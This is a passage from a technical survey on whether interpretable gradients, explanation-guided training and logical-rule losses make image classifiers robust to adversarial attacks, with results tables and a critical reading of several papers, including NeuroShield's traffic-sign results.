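Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing produces clear gradients, as adversarial training does. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Changing an image's pixels to raise an ordinary network's score for another class usually produces a grainy version of the original. With a smoothed or adversarially trained classifier, the same process produces an image that resembles the other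 class. Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned.

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all pixel arrays. This part is often called the data manifold, and most directions lead away from it into noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers one explanation for aligned gradients, arguing that they arise when a classifier is more robust off the manifold than on it. As *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarises the argument, such a classifier's gradients must lie roughly along the manifold, so following them changes the image in ways that real images also vary. The 2023 paper also distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently, so making a model more robust does not necessarily make its gradients clearer.

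Another part of the effect comes from the norm that limits the attack. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied why the saliency maps of robust models have so few bright pixels. For two-layer ReLU networks, they proved that a close relative of adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises a sum of two terms: the average size of the input gradient and a measure of the network's complexity. If the attack has an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant size is the ℓ1 norm. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the sum is

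$$\|w\|_1 + \alpha\,\|w\|_2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Statisticians have long used the ℓ1 term to push most weights to zero. The proof is for a limit in which the budget shrinks to zero while the data and the network grow, but Lunk and colleagues also measured smaller ℓ1 norms and sparser maps in networks trained at ordinary budgets. A map with few bright pixels looks tidy to a person, yet on this account the tidiness comes from the shape of the attacker's budget and requires no knowledge of objects.

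The saliency maps of robust models aren't better in every respect either. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes them steadier under input noise but can make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output. The effect may also be weaker outside images. In a bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) searched for inputs that would change a model's prediction and measured how realistic they were. Robust models gave more realistic inputs for handwritten digits, but for a table of housing data this was clearly true only near the decision boundary.

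None of this establishes the reverse claim, and the best-known theorem points only one way. Take the predicted class and its closest rival, and let $g$ be the input gradient of the gap between their scores. The linearised robustness $\hat\rho(x)$ is the gap divided by $\|g\|_2$, which is the distance an ℓ2 attacker would have to cover if the scores were linear. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) restates the theorem of Etmann and colleagues as an upper bound:

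$$\hat\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^{+}(x) + \text{error}, \qquad \alpha^{+}(x) = \frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|_2} .$$

If the error is small, a network with high robustness must also have high alignment, but the bound sets no minimum robustness for a network with high alignment. For example, a linear classifier with score $w\cdot x + b$ has gradient $w$ and alignment $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|_2$ for any value of $b$. Choosing $b$ close to $-w\cdot x$ puts the decision boundary so close to the image that a tiny perturbation crosses it, without changing the saliency map.

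Neural networks have a further loophole. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, a result that *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts. To see how, add the same function $h(x)$ to the score of every class. The probabilities don't change, because

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}} ,$$

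but the saliency map of class $c$ changes from $\nabla f_c$ to $\nabla f_c + \nabla h$. With a suitable $h$, the map can show almost any picture. The gradient of the loss, which FGSM and PGD follow, stays the same, since $h$ cancels there too. A network could therefore satisfy a rule about the gradient of one class score and remain exactly as easy to attack as before. Whether training finds this shortcut or a robust network is a matter for experiment.

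### Interpretation Regularization

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to have interpretable gradients and then attacked them. Their method, Interpretation Regularization, adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} \;-\; \lambda_d \cos\!\big(\nabla_x f_y(x),\, I(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m \big\|\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\|_2 .$$

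Here $f_y$ is the score of the true class and $I(x)$ is a target saliency map for the image. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so it constrains only the pattern of the gradient. The second term, a version of the input-gradient penalty, keeps the gradient small.

The target maps come from another network, the teacher. A plain gradient map is noisy, so Noack and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averages the teacher's gradients over noisy copies of the image:

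$$I(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x f^{\text{teacher}}_y(x+e_i) .$$

They took $N=50$ copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They then set every value within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero, leaving only the strongest evidence. In their main experiments, the teacher was an adversarially trained network.

They argue that the gradient's direction matters even though the attacker chooses the perturbation after training and can always aim it along whichever direction the network is most sensitive to. They reason that a network can't be insensitive to everything and still classify images. If the total size of the gradient is limited, it is better for the network to be sensitive to features that small perturbations can't change much, and they conjecture that the features people find meaningful are of this kind.

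The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a teacher trained on ℓ2 perturbations of up to 80/255, or about 0.31. All networks use the same Wide ResNet architecture with 36.5 million parameters. The attack is 40-step PGD. The Jacobian penalty limits the size of the gradients of all class scores but does not constrain their direction.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, ε = 80/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
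|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.01% |
| Jacobian penalty | 85.41% | 58.96% | 2.51% |
| Maps from a robust model, pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 58.20% | 1.87% |
| SmoothGrad maps from a non-robust model | 84.39% | 53.84% | 1.84% |
| Plain gradient maps from a robust model | 85.39% | 62.45% | 8.20% |
| SmoothGrad maps from a robust model | 85.69% | 63.71% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training (the teacher) | 90.34% | 75.14% | 25.37% |

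The ℓ2 column suggests that small gradients account for most of the robustness to weak attacks. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the target maps, yet the network trained on shuffled maps still reaches 58.20%, keeping about nine tenths of the improvement over standard training. At ℓ∞ 8/255, a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than five times the teacher's training budget. Against these stronger attacks, the Jacobian penalty and the shuffled maps leave the network with almost no robustness, while intact maps from the robust teacher give 14.25%.

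The student is still worse than its teacher on every measure in the table, including clean accuracy. With a teacher trained at the larger ℓ2 budget of 320/255, the order at ℓ∞ 8/255 is the same: 11.23% for the Jacobian penalty, 18.78% for SmoothGrad maps and 38.40% for adversarial training. The maps' advantage over the Jacobian penalty falls from 11.7 points to 7.6, so it does not grow with the teacher's robustness.

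Noack and colleagues tuned $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_m$ for the plain gradient maps of the robust model and reused the same values for all other maps, so the shuffled and non-robust maps might have done somewhat better with their own settings. The accuracies are averages over three random restarts of the attack. A stricter test would count an image as robust only if all three runs failed.

### Readable maps or a copied teacher

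Every useful map in this experiment came from a network that was already robust. Noack and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a practical defence, because anyone who can use it already has an adversarially trained network. The result is also hard to interpret, because a gradient map describes how the teacher's score changes around an image, and a student that reproduces the map at every training image has copied part of the teacher's function. This copying might make the student more robust even if no person could make sense of the maps.

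They have two replies. First, SmoothGrad maps work better than plain gradient maps from the same teacher, and people find SmoothGrad maps easier to read. Second, the student sometimes beats the teacher, which shouldn't happen if it is simply copying. On MNIST, under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.25, the student trained on SmoothGrad maps has an accuracy of 41.22%, against 32.07% for the teacher. At 0.30, the figures are 11.52% and 5.46%.

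Neither reply is conclusive. A SmoothGrad map averages the teacher's gradients at 50 points, so it also contains more information about the teacher than a gradient at one point. Copying the teacher would therefore produce the same improvement. At a budget of 0.30, even the student with completely shuffled maps beats the teacher, with 7.58%. Part of the student's advantage at large budgets must then come from the penalty on gradient size, which the teacher's training did not include. At 0.25, the shuffled maps give only 26.26%, so the pattern of the maps does matter there.

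To isolate the effect of how values are arranged in the target maps, Noack and colleagues made ten sets of MNIST maps with 10% to 100% of the pixels shuffled. Shuffling changes the arrangement but keeps each map's mean and spread. They trained networks on each set with the same settings and attacked them with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Adversarial accuracy fell as more pixels were shuffled. Clean accuracy also fell, from 98.13% to 97.37%.

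In the same experiment, the networks' gradients became smaller as the share of shuffled pixels grew. If only gradient size mattered, adversarial accuracy should have risen, but it did not. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the target map contributes to robustness beyond the effect of gradient size. It also agrees with another measurement, in which the Jacobian penalty gave smaller gradients than Interpretation Regularization but lower accuracy under every attack.

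On MNIST, however, the maps' content contributes only modestly. At this budget, an ordinary network has an accuracy of 9.32%, one trained to match completely shuffled maps reaches 54.36%, and one trained to match intact SmoothGrad maps reaches 66.92%. The shuffled maps, though meaningless as targets, therefore produce 78% of the gain. Shuffling also can't show whether the rest comes from what a person sees in the map or from what the teacher computed, because it destroys both.

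A better test would use maps that people can read but that don't come from a robust model. The closest maps in this study are the SmoothGrad maps of the non-robust network, which Noack and colleagues note sometimes pick out important features, such as a bird's head and neck. But on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, they did no better than shuffled maps (1.84% against 1.87%). This is some evidence for copying, although the maps may not have been readable enough.

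*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses an image's saliency map during training to imitate the effect of adversarial perturbations, and reports larger improvements with finer and stronger maps. This raises the same difficulty, because a finer map may be easier for a person to read but also gives the network more detailed information about which pixels an attack would change.

### Aligned gradients without a robust teacher

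Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, object to methods with a robust teacher for exactly this reason: they rely on earlier adversarial training, and so can't show that aligned gradients produce robustness by themselves. Their own loss has no teacher of this kind and no attacked images:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \Big(1 - \cos\!\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big).$$

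The sum runs over all $C$ classes. For each class $t$, the target $g(x,t)$ is the direction in which the image should change to look more like that class. A photograph of a dog has one target pointing towards cats, another towards lorries, and so on. Because the targets differ, adding the same function to every class score can't make the gradients match all of them exactly, so the loophole of Srinivas and Fleuret is narrower here than in Interpretation Regularization. The loss has no penalty on the gradient's size.

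Three of the four sources for the targets use a template image $r_t$ for class $t$ and set $g(x,t) = r_t - x$. The template is an arbitrary training image of the class, the mean of all its training images, or the class member closest to $x$.

It is easy to work out what kind of classifier this rule asks for. If the gradient of each score were exactly $r_t - x$ everywhere, then

$$f_t(x) = -\tfrac12\,\|x-r_t\|_2^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad f_t(x)-f_s(x) = (r_t-r_s)\cdot x + \text{constant}.$$

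Apart from the effect of the constants, the network would choose the class with the nearest template, and if the templates were fixed, the boundary between any two classes would be flat. The cosine does not depend on vector length, so each score in a real network only has to fall with distance from the template. A nearest-template classifier recognises photographs poorly, but its scores have no sharp bends for an attacker to exploit.

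The fourth source is a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Such a model estimates the score function, which is the direction in which a noisy image $x_t$ becomes more probable. (The subscript here stands for the noise level and not for a class.) Bayes' rule turns two score functions into the gradient of a classifier:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y\mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t).$$

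The first term on the right makes the image more like a typical member of class $y$, and the second subtracts whatever would make it more typical of images in general, regardless of class. Ganz and colleagues use this difference at a medium noise level as the target for the clean image. At low noise levels, the two terms are almost identical and the difference is meaningless to a person. At high levels, the difference has little to do with the particular image.

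They first tried the nearest-neighbour targets on a toy problem with two input values. All points lie on a line in the plane, in six clusters that alternate between two classes. A point's distance from the line has no bearing on its class, but an ordinary network puts its decision boundary very close to the line, so a small step off the line changes the prediction. This is the off-manifold explanation in its simplest form. The rule works here as its designers hoped. Both networks classify every clean test point correctly, but under a PGD attack too weak to move a point into the next cluster, the ordinary network's accuracy is 0.0% and the aligned network's is 75.5%.

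On real images they tested with AutoAttack. The table shows CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned with the nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned with the class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned with diffusion-model gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
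| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four kinds of target make the network substantially more robust, and none of them uses an attack or a robust classifier. The reverse claim is therefore at least partly true, in that a rule about the direction of the gradient can produce real robustness. With the diffusion-model targets, the network scores below adversarial training for the same norm, by about five points against ℓ2 perturbations and nearly 14 points against ℓ∞ perturbations. The ℓ∞ gap would be wider against a stronger baseline, such as the ResNet-18 on RobustBench that reaches 52.48% without synthetic images.

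The method did best in settings where adversarial training does badly. On STL, a dataset of larger pictures with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-model targets gave 43.53% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 20 points higher. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 61.02% under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 42.99% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method did worse than adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks, scoring only 8.24% to its 14.63%.

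A network may also resist unfamiliar attacks better if it wasn't trained against a particular one. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the ℓ2 budget to 1.0, the ResNet-18 trained with diffusion-model targets kept 30.43% accuracy, more than either adversarially trained network. At twice the ℓ∞ budget, however, it kept 1.92%, while the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 8.02%.

The ranking of the simple templates gives some reason to doubt that these networks owe their robustness to gradients that people can understand. One arbitrary picture of a horse, used for every image in the dataset, worked better than the horse most similar to each image. Ganz and colleagues note a ghosting effect in all the template targets, because each is the difference of two pictures. A person would hardly accept such a picture as an explanation. The formula above makes the result easier to understand, because a fixed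 template requires a smooth score, whereas a nearest neighbour changes abruptly from one image to the next.

The diffusion model raises a similar question. It was not trained on attacks, but it supplies the gradient of an ideal classifier for images with a lot of noise. Such a classifier has to ignore small random changes, much as a classifier does under randomized smoothing. The student may therefore still be copying a robust function, even though that function did not come from adversarial training. Training may also have reduced the gradient's size, although the loss does not constrain it. Comparing gradient norms before and after training would show how much of the effect is due to direction alone.

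Ganz and colleagues offer further evidence that gradient direction matters for robustness. When they raised $\lambda$, the networks had visibly better-aligned gradients and higher adversarial accuracy. The heavier penalty may also have smoothed the networks in other ways.

They also added the alignment loss to adversarial training, which is the kind of ablation needed to test the reverse claim. One of their two baselines was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs for clean and attacked images.

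| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| The same with aligned gradients | 85.54% | 61.73% | 23.52% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, ℓ∞ TRADES | 83.04% | 57.41% | 43.54% |
| The same with aligned gradients | 84.59% | 62.66% | 45.78% |

The gains are 0.9 and 2.2 points for the norm used in training, and 3.9 and 5.3 points for the other norm. The rule therefore improves on adversarial training, mostly when the training and test attacks differ. But the Wide ResNet scores well below RobustBench's much smaller ResNet-18 both with and without the rule, and a gain over such a weak baseline may not hold over a stronger one.

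### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine an explanation-based rule with adversarial training from the start. Their method, EGAT, constrains a different kind of saliency map. Grad-CAM uses the activation maps $A^k$ inside a convolutional network, each of which records where in the image the network has detected some feature. It weights each map by the average effect of its activations on the class score and keeps the positive part of the sum:

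$$\Phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} ,$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. The result is a coarse heatmap of the image. The training loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{egl}} + L_{\text{reg}} .$$

- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on clean images.
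- $L_{\text{adv}}$ uses PGD to generate an attacked version of each image. It penalises the difference between the two output distributions and, with a weight of 0.2, the difference between the two heatmaps.
- $L_{\text{egl}}$, the explanation-guided loss, compares the heatmap $\Phi(x)$ with a guide map $M(x)$ that marks where the network should look.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ trains on blends of two images from the same class. It also asks that the heatmap of the blend match the blend of the heatmaps, and that heatmaps be small overall.

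In earlier work on guided explanations, a person usually drew the guide map. To save this effort, Chen and colleagues convert the image to greyscale and use each pixel's brightness as its target. They argue that greyscale brings out contrast and object boundaries, which often coincide with meaningful parts of the image. But the target is brightness itself, and bright areas aren't necessarily important. In the usual conversion, pure red is about 30% as bright as white, so for a stop sign against a pale sky, this guide map pushes the network to attend more to the sky than to the sign.

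They tested the method with a ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs, or domains. Four come from VLCS, which has everyday images in five classes, and four from Terra Incognita, which has pictures of animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. The main attack was PGD with 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, or about 5/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used FGSM, a version of FGSM with momentum, and an attack based on a diffusion model.

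The abstract reports a 37% gain in adversarial accuracy without naming the baseline. EGAT's accuracy under PGD attack averages 56.5% over the eight domains. That is 32.6 points more than the strongest of the six competing methods, 36.8 points more than another, and 43.4 points more than ordinary training, so the 37% is probably in percentage points. The six competitors include gradient penalties, methods that guide or vary a model's saliency maps, and methods for handling new domains. Standard PGD adversarial training is not among them, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the explanations.

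### What the ablation attributes to guidance

Chen and colleagues report an ablation that comes closer to answering that question. In one variant, they removed the explanation-guided loss and kept the other three terms. The table gives this variant's accuracy under the same PGD attack.

| Domain | Ordinary training | EGAT without the explanation-guided loss | Full EGAT | Effect of guidance (points) |
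|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 97.34% | 98.23% | +0.89 |
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 55.66% | 55.66% | 0.00 |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 55.23% | 52.19% | −3.04 |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 47.59% | 45.18% | −2.41 |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 54.33% | 54.52% | +0.19 |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 49.60% | 48.34% | −1.26 |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 42.82% | 42.40% | −0.42 |
| Location 100 | 12.13% | 62.40% | 55.27% | −7.13 |

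Dropping the guidance raised adversarial accuracy in five of the eight domains, left it unchanged in one, and lowered it slightly in two. The average without guidance was 58.1%, 1.6 points higher than with the full method. There are no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but these results are no evidence that guidance makes the network more robust. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the variant without guidance can be more robust, and call it a reasonable choice when nobody needs the explanations.

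Guidance without adversarial training improved adversarial accuracy only a little in most domains. On LabelMe it reached 11.32%, compared with 4.24% for ordinary training and 55.66% for the full method. On SUN09 it reached 7.42%, hardly better than ordinary training. The gains were larger at Location 38, from 9.82% to 36.22%, and at Location 100, from 12.13% to 26.64%. But this variant also kept $L_{\text{reg}}$, which uses blended images and adds its own constraints on the heatmaps, so even these larger gains may not come from the guide map.

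The ablation results count against the guide map, but they leave open whether a stable heatmap contributes to robustness. The term that keeps the heatmap stable under attack is part of $L_{\text{adv}}$, so it remains when the explanation-guided loss is removed and is dropped only along with the attacked images. No variant has adversarial training without any constraint on explanations. Setting the weight of 0.2 to zero and removing the heatmap terms from $L_{\text{reg}}$ would be enough to test this.

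One possible reason alignment helps a little in the experiments of Ganz and colleagues but not here is that their loss acts on the input gradient, which is closely related to the quantity an attacker follows. A Grad-CAM heatmap shows which region of the image matters, but not how much the output changes when someone alters a pixel in that region. Chen and colleagues argue theoretically that stable explanations limit the effect of changes to the background, but their argument treats the explanation as the input gradient, whereas the main experiments use Grad-CAM. It also assumes that the object stays the same, but PGD changes both the object and the background. Another possible reason is the poor quality of the guide maps.

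Guidance did improve clean accuracy. Excluding Caltech101, the full method beat the variant without guidance in six of seven domains, and by 1.3 points on average across all seven. The largest gain was on LabelMe, from 74.05% to 78.74%. The guide map seems to have recovered some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar pattern for a method that uses the locations of salient features during adversarial training to help the network keep some useful features it would otherwise lose. Despite its title, the paper concludes that the method has higher clean accuracy than others requiring similar computation, but only comparable adversarial accuracy.

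Guidance had a mixed effect on the explanations themselves, which Chen and colleagues assessed with two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted region is removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only that region remains, and should be low. Guidance improved comprehensiveness in four of the eight domains, raising it from 59.66 to 86.47 at Location 100, and worsened it in the other four. It improved sufficiency in only two domains.

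Better guide maps helped most with unfamiliar images. Chen and colleagues trained EGAT on one VLCS domain and measured its clean accuracy on the others. Replacing the greyscale maps with maps labelled by people raised accuracy from 39.04% to 45.44% on SUN09 and from 46.59% to 56.80% on VOC2007. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale maps lowered it to 37.42% on SUN09 and 40.96% on VOC2007. Human knowledge about where to look thus helped when the background changed between training and testing, which is the same kind of problem as the misleading patches of Ross and colleagues.

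## Logical rules in the training loss

A saliency map can show that a network's output depended on the stop sign, but not that the network detected an octagon. Some researchers therefore give the network extra outputs for attributes such as shape and colour, and write rules over those outputs, such as "if the class is 'stop', the shape is an octagon". In ordinary logic this rule is either true or false, but gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually with the weights, so researchers turn the rule into a loss that grows as the outputs move further from satisfying it.

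### From an implication to a number

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from probabilities. A network gives each of several true-or-false statements a probability $p_i$. Imagine drawing a truth value for each statement independently, using these probabilities. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the drawn values satisfy the rule $\alpha$:

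$$L_{\text{sem}}(\alpha,p) = -\log \sum_{x \,\models\, \alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i).$$

The sum runs over every combination $x$ of truth values that satisfies the rule. "Stop implies octagon" fails for only one of the four combinations, a stop sign that is not an octagon. If the network gives "stop" the probability $p_s$ and "octagon" the probability $p_o$, the loss is

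$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\log\big(1-p_s(1-p_o)\big).$$

Xu and colleagues prove that their loss is the only function that satisfies their axioms, up to a constant factor. The axioms imply that logically equivalent rules always have the same loss, whereas in fuzzy logic the loss can depend on how the rule is written.

Their experiments concern learning from few labels and predicting structured outputs such as rankings, not robustness. In one, they applied the rule "exactly one class is true" to unlabelled digits. With 100 labelled MNIST images, this raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. With a penalty on uncertain predictions instead of the logical rule, accuracy reached 96.27%.

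Soft implication compares the two confidences directly. NeuroShield, the traffic-sign system of Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues, uses

$$T(\text{stop}\Rightarrow\text{octagon}) = \min\!\Big(\frac{p_o}{p_s},\,1\Big), \qquad L = -\log T,$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. DL2, a system that Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built for training networks with logical constraints, offers another translation. A comparison such as $p_s \le p_o$ becomes $\max(p_s-p_o,\,0)$, "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. The table applies each formula to the stop-sign rule, written for DL2 as $p_s \le p_o$.

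| Confidence in "stop" | Confidence in "octagon" | Semantic loss | Soft implication | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

When the stop sign and octagon confidences are both 0.5, the semantic loss is still positive, because there is a 25% chance of drawing a stop sign that is not an octagon. The soft implication and DL2 losses are zero there, and stay zero under any small change that keeps the octagon confidence at least as high as the stop sign confidence. Their gradient vanishes as soon as the network satisfies the rule, which is a problem for anyone using the same loss to search for violations.

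All three losses also fall when the network becomes less confident in "stop". A network that never predicts a stop sign satisfies the rule perfectly, so the ordinary classification loss has to prevent this.

### NeuroShield's joint loss

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues trained NeuroShield on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They modified a ResNet-18 to keep more spatial detail in its early layers, since the signs are small. The attribute heads are small two-layer networks that predict attributes such as shape, fill colour and icon type from the same 512 numbers as the classifier. A hand-written dictionary lists the attributes of every class. They trained for only ten epochs, or passes through the data, in the hope that the network would not have time to overfit to low-level patterns. In the adversarially trained versions, they generated an FGSM or PGD copy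 of every image at a budget of 8/255 and applied all the losses to both copies. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_{\text{logic}}\,L_{\text{joint}} + \lambda_{\text{sem}}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

They call the last term a semantic loss, but it differs from the one above. It draws the predicted distribution $p$ towards a distribution $q$ that is uniform over all the classes that share the true class's attributes, such as the speed-limit signs. This should make mistakes milder, because a network that misclassifies a sign would at least choose a similar one. The term also works against the classification loss. With a group of eight classes and $\lambda_{\text{sem}}=1$, their sum is smallest when the true class has a probability of only $(1+\tfrac18)/2 \approx 0.56$.

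For the logic term, they first used a separate soft implication for each attribute. This had little effect on robustness in preliminary tests, so they combined the attributes into one joint rule:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\log T_{\text{joint}}, \qquad T_{\text{joint}} = \min\!\Big(\frac{\prod_j p_j^{\,w_j}}{p_{\text{cls}}},\,1\Big).$$

Here $p_{\text{cls}}$ is the confidence in the predicted class and $p_j$ is the confidence in its $j$-th attribute. After each epoch, they raise the weights $w_j$ of the attributes that the network predicts least accurately.

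Suppose all weights are 1 and the network is 90% confident in "stop". It detects the red fill and the stop lettering with a confidence of 0.95 each, but the octagon with only 0.3. Then

$$T_{\text{joint}} = \frac{0.3\times0.95\times0.95}{0.9}\approx 0.30, \qquad L_{\text{joint}}\approx 1.20 .$$

If the octagon also has a confidence of 0.95, $T_{\text{joint}}$ rises to about 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. With separate implications, the losses would be 1.10 and 0, so the joint rule is only slightly stricter in this example.

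Expanding the logarithm shows what the joint loss trains. As long as it is positive,

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \sum_j w_j\,(-\log p_j) \;-\; (-\log p_{\text{cls}}).$$

On a correctly classified image, the sum is the usual cross-entropy for the attribute labels, and the subtracted part is the cross-entropy for the class. With $\lambda_{\text{logic}}=1$, the subtracted part cancels the classification loss, leaving only the attribute terms and the group term. The joint loss is therefore close to ordinary training on extra labels. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues do not discuss this or report the ablation it suggests, which would use the same network and attacked images but train the attribute heads on their labels without any implication.

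### Consistent mistakes

The joint loss compares a predicted class with that class's own attributes and does not use the true label. It therefore does not penalise an attack that produces a wrong class together with the attributes that match it. If the network classifies the stop sign as a speed limit sign with a confidence of 0.9, and detects three speed limit attributes with a confidence of 0.95 each, the joint loss is 0.05, the same as for the correct answer.

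During training, the classification loss still penalises such consistent mistakes on the attacked images that FGSM or PGD finds, but after training an attacker can look for other images that cause them. The design even makes consistent mistakes more likely, because every head takes the same 512 numbers as input. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues want each class to occupy its own rule-consistent region in the space of these numbers. If they succeed, an attacker who pushes an image from the "stop" region into the "speed limit" region changes the class and its attributes together.

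Some attacks can succeed without changing the attributes. NeuroShield's rules treat all speed-limit signs as equivalent, so an attack that makes the classifier read a limit of 30 as 120 violates none of the rules, even though this could be one of the most dangerous mistakes for a car.

In an experiment reported in *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) show that consistency gives little protection. They attached linear classifiers to the hidden layers of already trained networks to detect concepts such as "octagonal" and "red". They then wrote rules relating the concepts to the classes, such as that a sign is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal, red and carries the stop lettering. Fuzzy logic gives each rule a truth value between 0 and 1, which PGD can lower or raise.

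Dankworth and colleagues' main attack lowers rule compliance. As a control, they also ran PGD in the opposite direction, so that the attacked images satisfied the rules better than the originals did. The five GTSRB networks still misclassified between 86.5% and 100% of these images, averaged over several runs. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the compliance may also be trivial, since "octagonal and red implies stop" holds for any image in which the network detects no octagon. They mention this weakness and therefore do not use rule compliance as their main measure.

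*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different threat, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that a hidden trigger later produces a chosen prediction. A logical layer can reject the chosen prediction if it contradicts the rules, but the model remains vulnerable when the prediction satisfies them. The neural part of the model learns the trigger in both cases.

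### NeuroShield's results and baseline

A rule that permits consistent mistakes could still improve robustness if training with it leads the network to use features that are harder to attack. The table gives the results Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
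| Rules only | 97.90% | 38.30% | 19.90% |
| FGSM images only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM and clean images | 96.40% | 46.70% | 34.10% |
| FGSM and clean images, with rules | 98.20% | 63.10% | 42.68% |
| PGD images only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD and clean images | 7.00% | 44.3% | 39.70% |
| PGD and clean images, with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.00% |

Without adversarial training, the rules lowered accuracy under PGD by 5.6 points, and Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues accept that logic alone is not enough. Their main claim is about combining the rules with PGD training, which brings the network to 56.00%, 17.35 points above training on PGD images alone.

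That baseline has a clean accuracy of 4.5%, which makes the comparison unusable. The attacker may always leave the image as it is, with $\delta = 0$. If the network gets the unaltered image wrong, the attack has already succeeded. For any network and any budget, then,

$$\text{true adversarial accuracy} \;\le\; \text{clean accuracy}.$$

The true adversarial accuracy of the two PGD baselines is at most 4.5% and 7.00%, not 38.65% and 39.70%. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the threat model. PGD made these networks more accurate, so it did not find the worst permitted perturbation.

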